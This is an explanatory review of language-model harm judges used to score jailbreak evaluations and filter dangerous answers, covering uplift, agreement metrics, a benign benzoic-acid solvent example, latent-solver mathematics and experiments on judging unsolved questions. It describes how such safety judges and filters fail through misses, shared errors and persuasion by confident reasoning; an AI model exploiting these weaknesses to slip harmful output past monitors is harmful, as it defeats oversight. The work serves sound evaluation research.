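# Do AI Judges of Harm Need Domain Expertise to Recognize Meaningful Uplift?

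## What a harm judge has to know

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer detailed questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. A few of those answers could help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's network. Developers want to catch such answers, but specialists cannot read every answer, so developers use another language model to read most of them. This model, called a harm judge, assesses whether, or how much, a text would help someone cause harm.

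Harm judges are used in three settings. Researchers use them to score evaluations that give a model dangerous requests and count how often it provides real help. Companies use them as filters that read a model's answers and block some of them before they reach the user. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists content classifiers among the safeguards that a developer should disclose. In training, a model can criticize and revise its own drafts against written principles, so the same system writes and judges the text.

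Most people could recognize that a text is about nerve agents, but very few could tell whether the synthesis it describes would work. A language model may have the same gap, and how much that matters depends on how its verdict will be used.

### Uplift

Evaluators ultimately want to know how much uplift an AI system gives, meaning how much better a person does at a task with it than with the other resources available, such as web search. A model that recites a textbook page gives no uplift to somebody who owns the textbook. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety framework, which sets its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" without quantifying "material".

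Others use "uplift" more loosely. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) limits it to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) compare how well a model and a tool such as a search engine perform on a set of tasks, without considering the person using them.

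*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) expresses uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with the AI system and H is their performance alone. If novices complete a laboratory task 20% of the time unaided and 30% of the time with a model, U is 1.5. But if they could never complete it unaided, H is 0 and U is infinite, whether the model raises their success rate to 1% or to 90%. The difference, HAI − H, distinguishes these cases because it is 1 percentage point in the first and 90 in the second.

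Either way, uplift is a fact about people doing things, and a harm judge sees only text. Its verdict is at best an estimate.

### Kinds of judge

The crudest tool, refusal matching, uses no language model. It searches a response for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every response without one as harmful. A trained classifier is a model tuned on labeled examples to sort texts into harmful and harmless. A prompted model is a general-purpose chatbot given an instruction, which may be as short as a request to rate harm from 1 to 5. A rubric grader is a prompted model that scores each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The rubric often comes from domain experts, people with advanced training in the field, such as doctoral-level biologists. Some rubric graders also get a trusted reference answer for comparison.

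*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to see whether it will produce harmful output. To judge the output, 39 papers used classifiers, 35 used language models with a judging prompt, 14 used refusal matching and 13 used human annotators, and many used several of these methods. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

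Studies disagree about how much structure a judge should have. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labeled answers, using the same underlying model for the five that need one. The best was JADES, which breaks each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set. StrongReject came second. It screens out refusals, then rates how specific and convincing the remaining answers are. A prompt that asks for one overall verdict did noticeably worse. But *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found that a single call containing the whole rubric beat a version that split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. Splitting more than doubled GPT-4.1's error on a set of answers to harmful requests.

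These results may be less contradictory than they look. JADES splits the request into sub-questions that contain some information about what a full answer would include, but splitting a general rubric doesn't add such information.

### Four questions in one verdict

In Pahlavan's *Recrystallization of Benzoic Acid*, a routine college chemistry exercise, students purify a gram of benzoic acid, a common food preservative. They heat it in about 20 ml of water until it dissolves, add another 10 to 15 ml, let the flask cool slowly, chill it in ice if needed, and filter off the crystals. The method works because benzoic acid is much more soluble in hot water than in cold. Near boiling, 20 ml of water can dissolve about 1.1 g. At 0 °C, the full 35 ml can dissolve only about 0.06 g, so nearly all of the gram crystallizes.

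If the handout said "ethanol" wherever it says "water", the procedure would fail. Benzoic acid is so soluble in ethanol that 35 ml would still hold about 7 g at −18 °C, far colder than the ice bath, so the gram would dissolve and none of it would crystallize on cooling. The altered handout would still look plausible, because Pahlavan lists ethanol among the most common solvents for the technique and the tone, steps and quantities would be the same.

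Suppose, purely for illustration, that the crystals were the key ingredient of something dangerous. A judge of either text then faces four questions:

1. Is the topic dangerous?
2. Is the text specific and complete?
3. Is it correct enough to work?
4. Does it add to what the person could find anyway?

Recognizing the topic takes the least knowledge. When a text names a substance, a judge that has seen the name in a list of hazards can flag it without knowing how the substance behaves in the lab. It would give the water and ethanol versions the same verdict. Some judges in effect assess only the topic. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI's Moderation classifier flagged 34 answers from Llama-3 that their human reader had not counted as harmful. Thirty-two of those were refusals, mostly to explain bombs or other weapons.

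To tell whether a text is specific and complete, a judge has to know what a usable procedure includes, such as amounts, temperatures and an order of steps. Much of this is form, and anyone who cooks could see that both versions have it. Language models still make mistakes here. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant and useful. It reports that language-model judges overrate answers that open with "Sure" and then provide nothing, even when the prompt tells the judge to treat them as harmless. A missing step is harder to see than an empty answer. Pahlavan's students scratch the inside of the flask if no crystals appear, and a reader would notice that a text had left this out only if they knew that crystals sometimes fail to form.

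Judging correctness requires some chemistry. To tell the two versions apart, a judge has to know, or be able to find out, how much benzoic acid stays dissolved in cold ethanol. Wan and colleagues had a similar problem with human annotators. An annotator with programming experience could judge whether a snippet of code would work, but might accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

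Many judges don't assess whether an answer is correct. StrongReject rates how convincing an answer is, not whether it is right. The labeling guideline in Wan and colleagues' study counts instructions for weapons or hacking as harmful even if the steps would not work. One judging prompt that Yang and colleagues reproduce lists "accuracy" as a factor to consider, but asking for accuracy does not give a judge the facts it needs to check an answer, such as those in a solubility table.

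A reference answer can stand in for some of the missing knowledge. With Pahlavan's handout as the trusted version, a judge with no knowledge of chemistry could compare the steps and find that the solvents differ. It could not tell whether the difference mattered, and it might mark down another solvent that works perfectly well. The comparison also has to catch small differences. Yang and colleagues found that ROUGE and METEOR, two old scores that measure how much wording a text shares with a reference, separated harmful from harmless answers better than language-model judges did, even though the scores contain no subject knowledge. But they would be nearly useless on the solvent pair, because swapping one word barely changes the overlap.

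Whether the text adds anything depends on what is already public and what this particular person could have found and understood. Pahlavan's handout is on a college website, so the water version, though specific and correct, gives next to no uplift to anyone with a search engine. A judge who knows no chemistry could discover that in seconds with web access, while a chemist might not know it without looking. Subject expertise is therefore only part of what a judge needs to reach the full verdict. Ackerman and colleagues had 15 experts rate a model's answers about bacterial threats, with separate scores for accuracy, completeness and novelty. The experts included doctoral-level microbiologists as well as specialists in biosecurity and in the covert operations of terrorists and states.

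### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a text that the judge calls dangerous although following it would not work or would add nothing. A miss is a text that the judge calls harmless although it contains working, hazardous detail. If the crystals were dangerous and neither version were public, a judge that flagged the ethanol version would raise a false alarm, and a judge that passed the water version would commit a miss. If the handout were back on the web, an evaluator measuring uplift should count a flag on the water version as a false alarm, but a company running a filter may still want to stop it.

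False alarms usually do more damage to measurements of uplift. Each one raises the measured rate, as Mu points out, because it counts a failed answer as a successful attack. A judge that cannot tell water from ethanol will also give the same score to a model that gets its solvents right and one that gets them wrong, so the evaluation misses the improvement it is meant to detect.

Misses matter more when a developer wants to argue that a model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which scores would "rule in" a dangerous capability and which would "rule out" one. If a judge raises many false alarms but seldom misses anything, a low score from it is good evidence for ruling the capability out, but a high score is weak evidence for ruling it in.

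A filter that only has to block harmful answers can get by with much less knowledge of what works, because misses are worse than false alarms. Little is lost if it blocks the ethanol version, since that recipe would have failed, but if it lets the water version through, it releases a working recipe that nobody can take back.

A harm judge cannot simply flag every chemical name. If ten of 100,000 chemistry questions a day draw a dangerous answer, a filter that wrongly stops 1% of the rest blocks about 1,000 legitimate answers to catch those ten. A better sense of which topics and which level of detail are hazardous would help, but knowing chemistry facts like the solubility of benzoic acid would do little to improve it.

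### Measures of agreement and discrimination

Researchers mostly test a harm judge by comparing its verdicts with a person's. Percent agreement is the share of items on which the two give the same verdict. When harmful texts are rare, it overstates how well a judge detects them. If an expert marks 10 texts in 100 as dangerous, a judge that calls everything harmless agrees with the expert 90% of the time but misses all 10 dangerous texts.

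Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader flags. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The judge that calls everything harmless has p = c = 0.9, so its kappa is 0.

The correction can be large in practice. Wan and colleagues had one person label 1,040 answers, of which 48 counted as harmful, and ran several automated judges on the same answers. The last two columns are calculated from the counts.

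| Judge | Flagged by the judge only | Flagged by the human only | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | 27 | 7 | 97% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20 | 3 | 98% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 21 | 97% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 45 | 35 | 92% | 0.21 |

OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 answers and the human flagged 48. Chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement at those rates, so their 92% agreement is poor.

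For scores on a scale, researchers often measure agreement between graders with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts and not from differences between the graders. Say an expert gives three texts 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, and a judge gives them 4, 7 and 10. The judge's scores have the same order and spacing as the expert's but are always two points higher. A version that measures only consistency gives 1, and a common version that measures agreement on the actual scores gives about 0.82, so it matters which one a paper reports.

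Mean absolute error is simpler. It is the average distance between the judge's score and the expert's. If the expert gives 6, 3 and 8 and the judge gives 5, 5 and 8, the errors are 1, 2 and 0, and the mean is 1. Dev and colleagues normalize the error to compare tests with different scales, so an error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 10 becomes 0.1. Like percent agreement, this measure makes a judge that gives every text the usual score look better than it is.

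The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, measures discrimination. The curve plots the share of dangerous texts that a judge flags against the share of harmless texts that it flags, as the cutoff for flagging moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two working recipes score 8 and 4, and two failing ones score 6 and 3. The working recipe has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and so does a judge that gives the water and ethanol versions identical scores, even if it reliably recognizes the topic.

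AUC covers every cutoff, so it can hide a badly chosen cutoff. When Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more out of 5 as harmful, one prompted judge reached a kappa of 0.65 against the human labels. Counting only scores of 5 as harmful lowered the kappa to 0.31, even though the judge's scores hadn't changed.

All of these measures compare the judge with a reference, and the reference can be wrong. If the human grader overlooked the ethanol, a judge that also overlooks it gets full marks. For this reason, Mu writes of "agreement" and avoids "correctness".

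## Formal models of judging without knowing the answer

Many harm judges have neither a reference answer nor any way to look up facts. In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) assume that such a judge works out its own answer and approves whatever matches, and they call it a latent solver. They designed the model for judges that decide which changes to keep in an AI agent's written instructions, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that use.

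### The latent solver

Suppose a question has k possible answers and only one is right. An author proposes an answer, and a judge that has not seen the right one must approve or reject it. The model makes three assumptions:

1. The judge works out its own answer independently of the author's, and gets it right with probability c. This probability is its competence.
2. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to land on any of the k − 1 wrong answers.
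3. The judge approves the author's answer if the two match and rejects it otherwise.

If the author is right, the judge approves exactly when it is also right, which has probability c. If the author is wrong, the judge approves only when it makes the same mistake. The judge is wrong with probability 1 − c, and when it is wrong, its mistake matches the author's with probability 1/(k − 1). It therefore approves a wrong answer with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).

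For a judge that can only approve or reject, the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones works out to ½(1 + T − F), where T is the share of right answers it approves and F is the share of wrong answers it approves. Substituting the two probabilities gives:

AUC = ½(1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)) = ½ + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1))

With four possible answers, a judge with a competence of 0.7 approves 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, which gives an AUC of 0.80.

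With k possible answers, the judge beats chance only if its competence exceeds 1/k. At a competence of 0.25 with four answers, it approves a quarter of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones, so its approval doesn't indicate whether an answer is right.

When answers are free text, k is in effect unlimited. Two independent mistakes almost never coincide, so the judge approves almost no wrong answers and the AUC becomes (1 + c)/2. The same competence therefore buys more discrimination when there are more ways to be wrong:

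| Competence | AUC, two answers | AUC, four answers | AUC, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Chen and colleagues treat these values as upper limits. Random noise in the judge's scores pulls the AUC toward 0.5, but never past it. In their experiments, discrimination was close to chance on research mathematics, where the judge could solve few of the problems.

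The model also predicts whether a judge will err more through misses (rejecting correct details) or false alarms (approving incorrect ones). In free text with independent mistakes, nearly all the errors are misses. For example, a judge with a competence of 0.7 would dismiss 30% of the correct details it read. A real AI judge may instead tend to believe whatever sounds plausible when it has no firm answer of its own, which would shift its errors toward false alarms.

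A judge can get a high AUC without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones, because some questions are easier than others. Suppose a model gets nine of ten attempts right on an easy question and one of ten right on a hard one. A judge could approve every answer to the easy question and reject every answer to the hard one without reading any of them. It would approve nine of the ten right answers and one of the ten wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.9. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues compare right and wrong answers only within the same question, which lowers this judge's AUC to 0.5.

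Harm judges can exploit topic in the same way. If a test set mixes working weapon recipes with questions about cooking, a judge could get an excellent AUC just by recognizing the topic. Pairs like the water and ethanol handouts prevent this because they differ only in whether they work.

### Shared errors

Independence is the weakest of the three assumptions. Language models learn from much of the same text, so if a popular website has a fact wrong, the author and the judge may both have it wrong.

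To allow for this, Chen and colleagues replace the second probability with ρ, the chance that the judge reaches the author's answer when the author is wrong. The AUC is then ½(1 + c − ρ). In the example with four answers and a competence of 0.7, independent errors give a ρ of 0.1. If the judge shares half of the author's errors, ρ is 0.5 and the AUC drops from 0.80 to 0.60. If it shares 70% of them, the AUC is 0.5, even though the judge gets most questions right. When errors coincide more often than they would by chance, a competence above 1/k is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an AUC above 0.5.

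In the extreme case, a model judging its own answers re-derives exactly what it wrote, so it approves every answer, right or wrong. T and F are then both 1 and the AUC is 0.5, however good the model is at the task.

Putting ρ = 1 and c = 0.7 into the formula gives a different result, 0.35, because the formula still assumes that the judge approves only 70% of right answers, as if it solved each problem independently. But a judge that repeats its own reasoning is right whenever the author was right, so it approves every right answer, and c can't stand in for T. A model whose answers vary between attempts falls somewhere between this case and independence. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves.

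Shared errors matter even more when a judge's verdicts feed into training. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a system that learns from a grader's approvals. The system keeps improving as long as the grader approves right answers more often than wrong ones, and noise only slows it down. If the grader approves both equally often, the system drifts. If it approves wrong answers more often, training makes the system worse. The researchers tested this by training a small model on Python programming tasks with rewards corrupted to varying degrees, and the shift from improvement to decline came where the theory predicted.

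A judge that is competent on average can still be on the wrong side of that line for a particular question. Suppose a judge mistakenly treats ethanol, rather than water, as the right solvent for benzoic acid. It will reject every answer that gives water and approve every answer that gives ethanol, so a chemistry model trained on its verdicts would learn to recommend ethanol, however accurate the judge is on other questions.

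### From one detail to a whole procedure

Chen and colleagues limit the latent solver to questions with a single right answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence. Both restrictions matter for harm judges. A procedure often has several acceptable solvents, temperatures or quantities, and a judge that approved only its own choice would reject recipes that work. A rubric or reference answer can let a judge assess answers it could not have produced. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with human graders of AI agents' plans fell from 92% to 81% without reference answers.

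Some checks are also easier than solving the problem. If the handout called for 35 liters of water in a small flask, a reader would see the mistake without knowing the right amount. Chen and colleagues give similar examples, such as checking units or a single step in someone else's proof. The model underestimates a judge that can use such checks.

The latent solver is therefore a much better model of judging one technical detail in a response, such as the choice of solvent, than of judging harm overall. It doesn't cover whether the topic is dangerous, the text is complete or the information is already public. A judge that can't assess the choice of solvent might still flag the right texts for other reasons.

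Small gaps in knowledge add up over a procedure. If a procedure has eight critical steps, and a judge assesses each one correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the judge has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of being right about all eight.

How this affects the verdict depends on how the judge combines the steps. If it calls a procedure workable only when it approves every step, it rejects 57% of the procedures that work. It accepts about 5% of procedures with one fatal flaw, because it would have to approve the flawed step (a 10% chance) and all seven good ones (48%). The AUC is 0.90 for a single step but 0.69 for the whole procedure.

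If a more lenient rule let the judge tolerate one step that looks wrong, it would reject only 19% of working procedures but approve 52% of those with a fatal flaw. Under either rule, the judge can't tell its own mistakes from the author's.

Real errors probably cluster, because a judge that doesn't understand a reaction is likely to get several of its steps wrong together. With clustered errors, a judge would be right about all eight steps more than 43% of the time, but it would also get more steps wrong in the procedures it doesn't understand.

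### Bias in a measured rate

An evaluator can misjudge some answers and still accurately estimate how often a model gives dangerous ones, if the false alarms and misses cancel out. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, work out how far off the estimate can be when they don't.

Let b be the true share of dangerous answers, p the share of dangerous answers that the judge flags, and q the share of harmless answers that it passes. The judge's bias is the rate it reports minus the true rate:

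bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

The first term is the share of all answers that are false alarms, and the second is the share that are misses. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are dangerous, and the judge misses 20% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The bias is 0.05 × 0.98 − 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.045, so the judge reports a rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true one. The judge is four times as likely to miss a dangerous answer as to flag a harmless one, but it still overestimates the rate because harmless answers are far more common.

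Agreement with experts puts only a loose limit on a judge's bias. A judge that agrees with experts on 88% of answers is wrong on the other 12%, and those errors could all go in the same direction. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are dangerous. With the same 88% agreement, the judge would report 42 dangerous answers if all 12 errors were false alarms, 18 if they were all misses, and the correct total of 30 if they were split evenly.

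A judge's errors can also raise the measured rate for one model and lower it for another. If one model gives dangerous answers 30% of the time and another 50%, a judge with 88% agreement on both could report 42% for the first and 38% for the second, reversing their order. That level of agreement alone rules out a reversal only if the true rates are more than 24 points apart. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that ranking them reliably from agreement alone would take agreement above 99% for every model.

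Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge can rank models backward when they are better than it is. Suppose a judge correctly answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets 5 more right and B gets 15 more. The judge marks these extra answers wrong because its own answers to those questions are wrong. It therefore agrees with A on 95 questions and with B on only 85, so the better model gets the lower score. This example is deliberately simplified, but the ranking was also badly scrambled when they used Llama 3 70B to grade ten leading models on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, even though the judge's own accuracy was 79%.

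Even a judge with steady error rates makes models look more alike than they are. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by T − F, the gap between the judge's two approval rates. In the latent solver example, that gap is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so if a new model gets 10 percentage points more of its technical details right, the measured improvement will be only 6 points.

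An evaluator who knew the judge's error rates could undo this shrinkage, but those rates may depend on which model's answers are being judged. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge two smaller models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The gap between the judge's approval rates was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. Error rates measured by testing a harm judge on last year's model may therefore not apply to a new one.

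### How many expert labels a judge can save

A safer correction uses expert labels on the model being evaluated. Suppose a judge flags 12% of a model's 10,000 answers. Experts then label a random 200 of the 10,000 and call 9% dangerous, while the judge flags 13% of the same 200. The judge seems to overstate the rate by 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 8%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes the bias on average, whatever errors the judge makes.

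The precision still depends heavily on those 200 labels. Another million verdicts from the judge would make the 12% more precise, but not the 4 points.

Dorner and colleagues show that using the judge's verdicts alongside a set of expert labels can increase the effective number of labels by a factor of at most 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. With a correlation of 0.6, 100 expert labels plus the judge's verdicts are as informative as at most 156 expert labels alone. A tenfold increase would need a correlation of about 0.95. This limit applies to any unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and doesn't model how they depend on the particular question.

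Their main theorem covers a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. If the judge agrees with the experts at least 50% of the time, but at a rate no higher than the model's own score, r² cannot exceed ½. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. An evaluation that would need 400 labels without a judge still needs at least 200 with one, however many verdicts the judge adds.

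When a judge errs as often as the model fails, experts need about as many labels to estimate how often the judge is wrong as they would to estimate how often the model is wrong. Any saving in labels then comes from combining the two estimates. In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot tasks, the best possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

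The theorem assumes that each answer passes or fails and that experts label a random sample. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that report probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. They also compare the judge's agreement with the model's score, assuming that judging and answering are about equally hard. If checking is much easier than answering, or there is plenty of data to train a specialized judge, the judge's agreement can be well above the model's score and the limit loosens. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can save up to a factor of four, and one that makes a tenth as many can save up to a factor of 20.

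In a test of technical accuracy, the model's score is the share of its answers that are correct. As models improve, judges must improve too, or the theorem will apply to them. In a safety test, the score is the share of answers that are safe. If 98% of a model's answers are safe, the theorem applies to any judge whose agreement is between 50% and 98%.

About 95% of the answers that Wan and colleagues labeled were harmless. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human labels 92% of the time, so the theorem applies, and the counts imply that adding its verdicts could have made a set of human labels only as informative as one 4% larger. Llama Guard 3 agreed 98% of the time, so the theorem does not apply to it, and its verdicts could have made the set as informative as one up to 2.7 times as large. But Wan and colleagues labeled instructions as harmful whether or not they would work. Llama Guard's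 result is evidence that a model can save labor on that judgment, which takes little expertise. The result may not carry over to labels from a chemist who checks the solvent.

Sometimes a developer needs only to show that dangerous answers are rarer than some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that estimates the judge's error rates from a small human-labeled set and requires a wider margin when that set is smaller. They also derive when using the judge improves the test. Suppose the limit is 5% and the model's true rate is 2%. By their formula for large samples, using a judge that catches 95% of dangerous answers is better than using the human labels alone if the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, but worse if it wrongly flags 2%.

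When a new model may know more biology than the judge, these results imply that experts must still do most of the labeling. A harm judge can somewhat reduce the number of expert labels needed, but an evaluation that would need hundreds without it will still need hundreds. The same limit applies to hiring laypeople in place of experts, because Dorner and colleagues' mathematics covers any cheap grader, human or machine.

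Choosing more carefully which answers to grade can save labels without a judge. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, used earlier models' results to pick the most informative questions, and matched the precision of random sampling with as few as a fifth as many questions. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports a smaller saving of 15% to 28% of expert labels across four benchmarks. Wu and colleagues' method needs earlier models' results on the same questions, which a developer writing a new test of dangerous capabilities won't have at first.

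## Experiments on whether a model can judge what it cannot solve

If judges behave like the latent solver, they should grade well on questions they can answer and poorly on the rest. Researchers can test this using exam questions that have known answers and are unrelated to harm. They first ask the judge the questions and record which ones it gets right, then have it grade other models' answers to the same questions.

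### Solved and unsolved questions

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) ran this test with 11 judges on 21 tasks, including grade-school mathematics, comparisons of chatbot replies and 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro. Three models, mostly weaker than the judges, wrote the answers. The prompt told each judge to work through the question itself before giving a verdict.

On MMLU-Pro, every judge scored far higher on the questions it could answer than on those it couldn't. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 90.8 on the former and 35.3 on the latter. F1 is the harmonic mean of the percentage of approved answers that were right and the percentage of right answers that the judge approved.

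This is weaker support for the latent solver than it looks, because F1 also depends on how many of the graded answers are right, and weaker models also tend to fail the questions that the judge can't solve. Suppose a hypothetical judge approves 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, whether or not it can solve the question. If 80 of 100 answers are right, it approves 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones, for an F1 of 90. If only 10 of 100 are right, it approves 9 right answers and 36 wrong ones, for an F1 of 33. Both scores are close to Gemini's, even though knowing the answer makes no difference to this judge's verdicts.

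Lin and colleagues also split the results by whether the graded answer was right. The judges generally did better on right answers than on wrong ones, even for questions they had failed themselves. Knowing the answer often didn't help them reject a wrong one. On MMLU-Pro questions they had solved, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% when the graded answer was wrong.

On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers the judges marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. A latent solver, which approves only answers that match its own, would approve too few if its errors were independent of the author's and the author did better than guessing. The judges evidently accepted many answers that they would not have given. A harm judge with the same bias would raise false alarms.

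Weaker judges can also be persuaded to approve wrong answers by the reasoning that accompanies them. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) had judges grade a small model's answers to factual questions, 23% of which were right. Llama 3 70B approved 58% of the wrong answers when it saw only the answer, and 74% when it also saw the small model's reasoning. GPT-4o approved about 30% in both cases. Judges that can't check a long, confident explanation seem to treat it as evidence, which is a concern for harm judges because most of what they read is long and confident.

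Lin and colleagues calculated partial correlations between whether a judge solved a question and whether it correctly graded an answer to that question, controlling for whether the answer was right. Of the 33 correlations, one for each of 11 judges on three datasets, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. The researchers conclude that the ability to judge is largely independent of the ability to answer.

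That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a judge can solve 70% of the questions, and it gives the right verdict on 85% of those and 60% of the others. The correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly is only 0.27, yet the judge errs more than twice as often on the questions it can't solve.

### Problems a judge can solve but misjudges

*S2J* (Sun, Yu et al., 2025) had models choose the better of two responses. Models that solved more problems were also better judges. When the prompt included the true answer, all of them reached about 95% accuracy, so their earlier mistakes came mostly from not knowing the answer.

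But the models also misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve. A coin flip would misjudge 50%, so 35.2% is a poor result. Of the problems it could solve, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, misjudged 34% in competition mathematics and 45% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen solved the problem correctly when asked to. As a judge, it praised the steps of a response that arrived at 4 and faulted the response that arrived at 10.

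Sun and colleagues reduced such errors by training Qwen to solve each problem as part of judging it, with half of the reward based on its solution and half on its verdict. Averaged over three sets of questions, the share of solvable problems that it misjudged fell from 37% to 21%. Rewarding only the verdict lowered the share to 30%, and rewarding only the solution raised it to 45%. Getting better at solving problems didn't teach the model to use its solutions when judging.

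Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, which makes the judge behave much more like the latent solver. On MMLU-Pro questions that the judges had solved, their scores on wrong answers rose to between 78% and 97%. Overall, though, the method helped only judges that could answer more than half of the MMLU-Pro questions. A judge given a wrong reference answer tends to mark down right answers.

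Room to reason also affects a judge's accuracy, though more room sometimes lowers it. *SLMJury* (2026) compared small judges that had to answer almost immediately with the same judges given room for thousands of words. With the extra room, a judge with one billion parameters went from 48% accuracy, about chance level, to 80% on easy science questions. A stronger judge, Qwen3-4B, gained 5 to 23 points on general tasks but lost 1 to 6 points on mathematics.

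A harm judge that misses a chemical error may therefore still know the relevant chemistry. An evaluator could ask the judge directly which solvent to use before concluding that it needs a chemist's help.

### From factual questions to research mathematics

Chen and colleagues tested the latent solver on five-option research mathematics questions, free-text factual questions, and the four-option questions of GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA. Claude Haiku, a small model, wrote the answers. They measured each judge's competence by having it answer the questions itself. The table gives that competence, followed by the judge's AUC.

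| Judge | Research mathematics | Factual questions | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 27%, 0.46 | 57%, 0.86 | 63%, 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 8%, 0.31 | 80%, 0.80 | 73%, 0.76 |
| MiMo-7B | 11%, 0.57 | 42%, 0.67 | 42%, 0.47 |
| Qwen-7B | 21%, 0.32 | 33%, 0.77 | 26%, 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 14%, 0.45 | 35%, 0.75 | 37%, 0.48 |

On research mathematics, no judge answered many more questions correctly than the 20% expected from guessing, and none could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek-V4-flash ran out of space on 75% of the problems, so its score of 8% may be too low. The failure reflects the limits of these judges rather than something about mathematics, so a model that could solve the problems should be able to grade them.

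Comparing answers only within the same question, to correct for easy questions, lowered Sonnet's AUC on factual questions from 0.86 to 0.74. This barely changed its mathematics result, and it wasn't possible on GPQA-Diamond because Haiku answered each question only once.

On GPQA-Diamond, only the two stronger judges were useful. The three smaller ones answered 26% to 42% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, but their verdicts were close to random. A judge with a little knowledge of graduate science may therefore still be no help in grading it.

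Chen and colleagues also checked whether AUC stayed below the ceiling that the latent solver predicts from competence, and it did in four of five comparisons with Claude judges. For Sonnet on factual questions, the ceiling was 0.78 and the corrected AUC was 0.74. The exception was Haiku on GPQA-Diamond, where the ceiling was 0.69 and the AUC was 0.79. The uncorrected effect of easy questions could explain the excess, or seeing a proposed answer could have helped Haiku solve questions it failed on its own.

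Published benchmark scores are a poor guide to a judge's competence. Sonnet scored 84% on the GPQA-Diamond questions it finished, but 63% when unfinished questions counted as failures. It scored 55% on newer questions of similar difficulty, which it was less likely to have seen in training.

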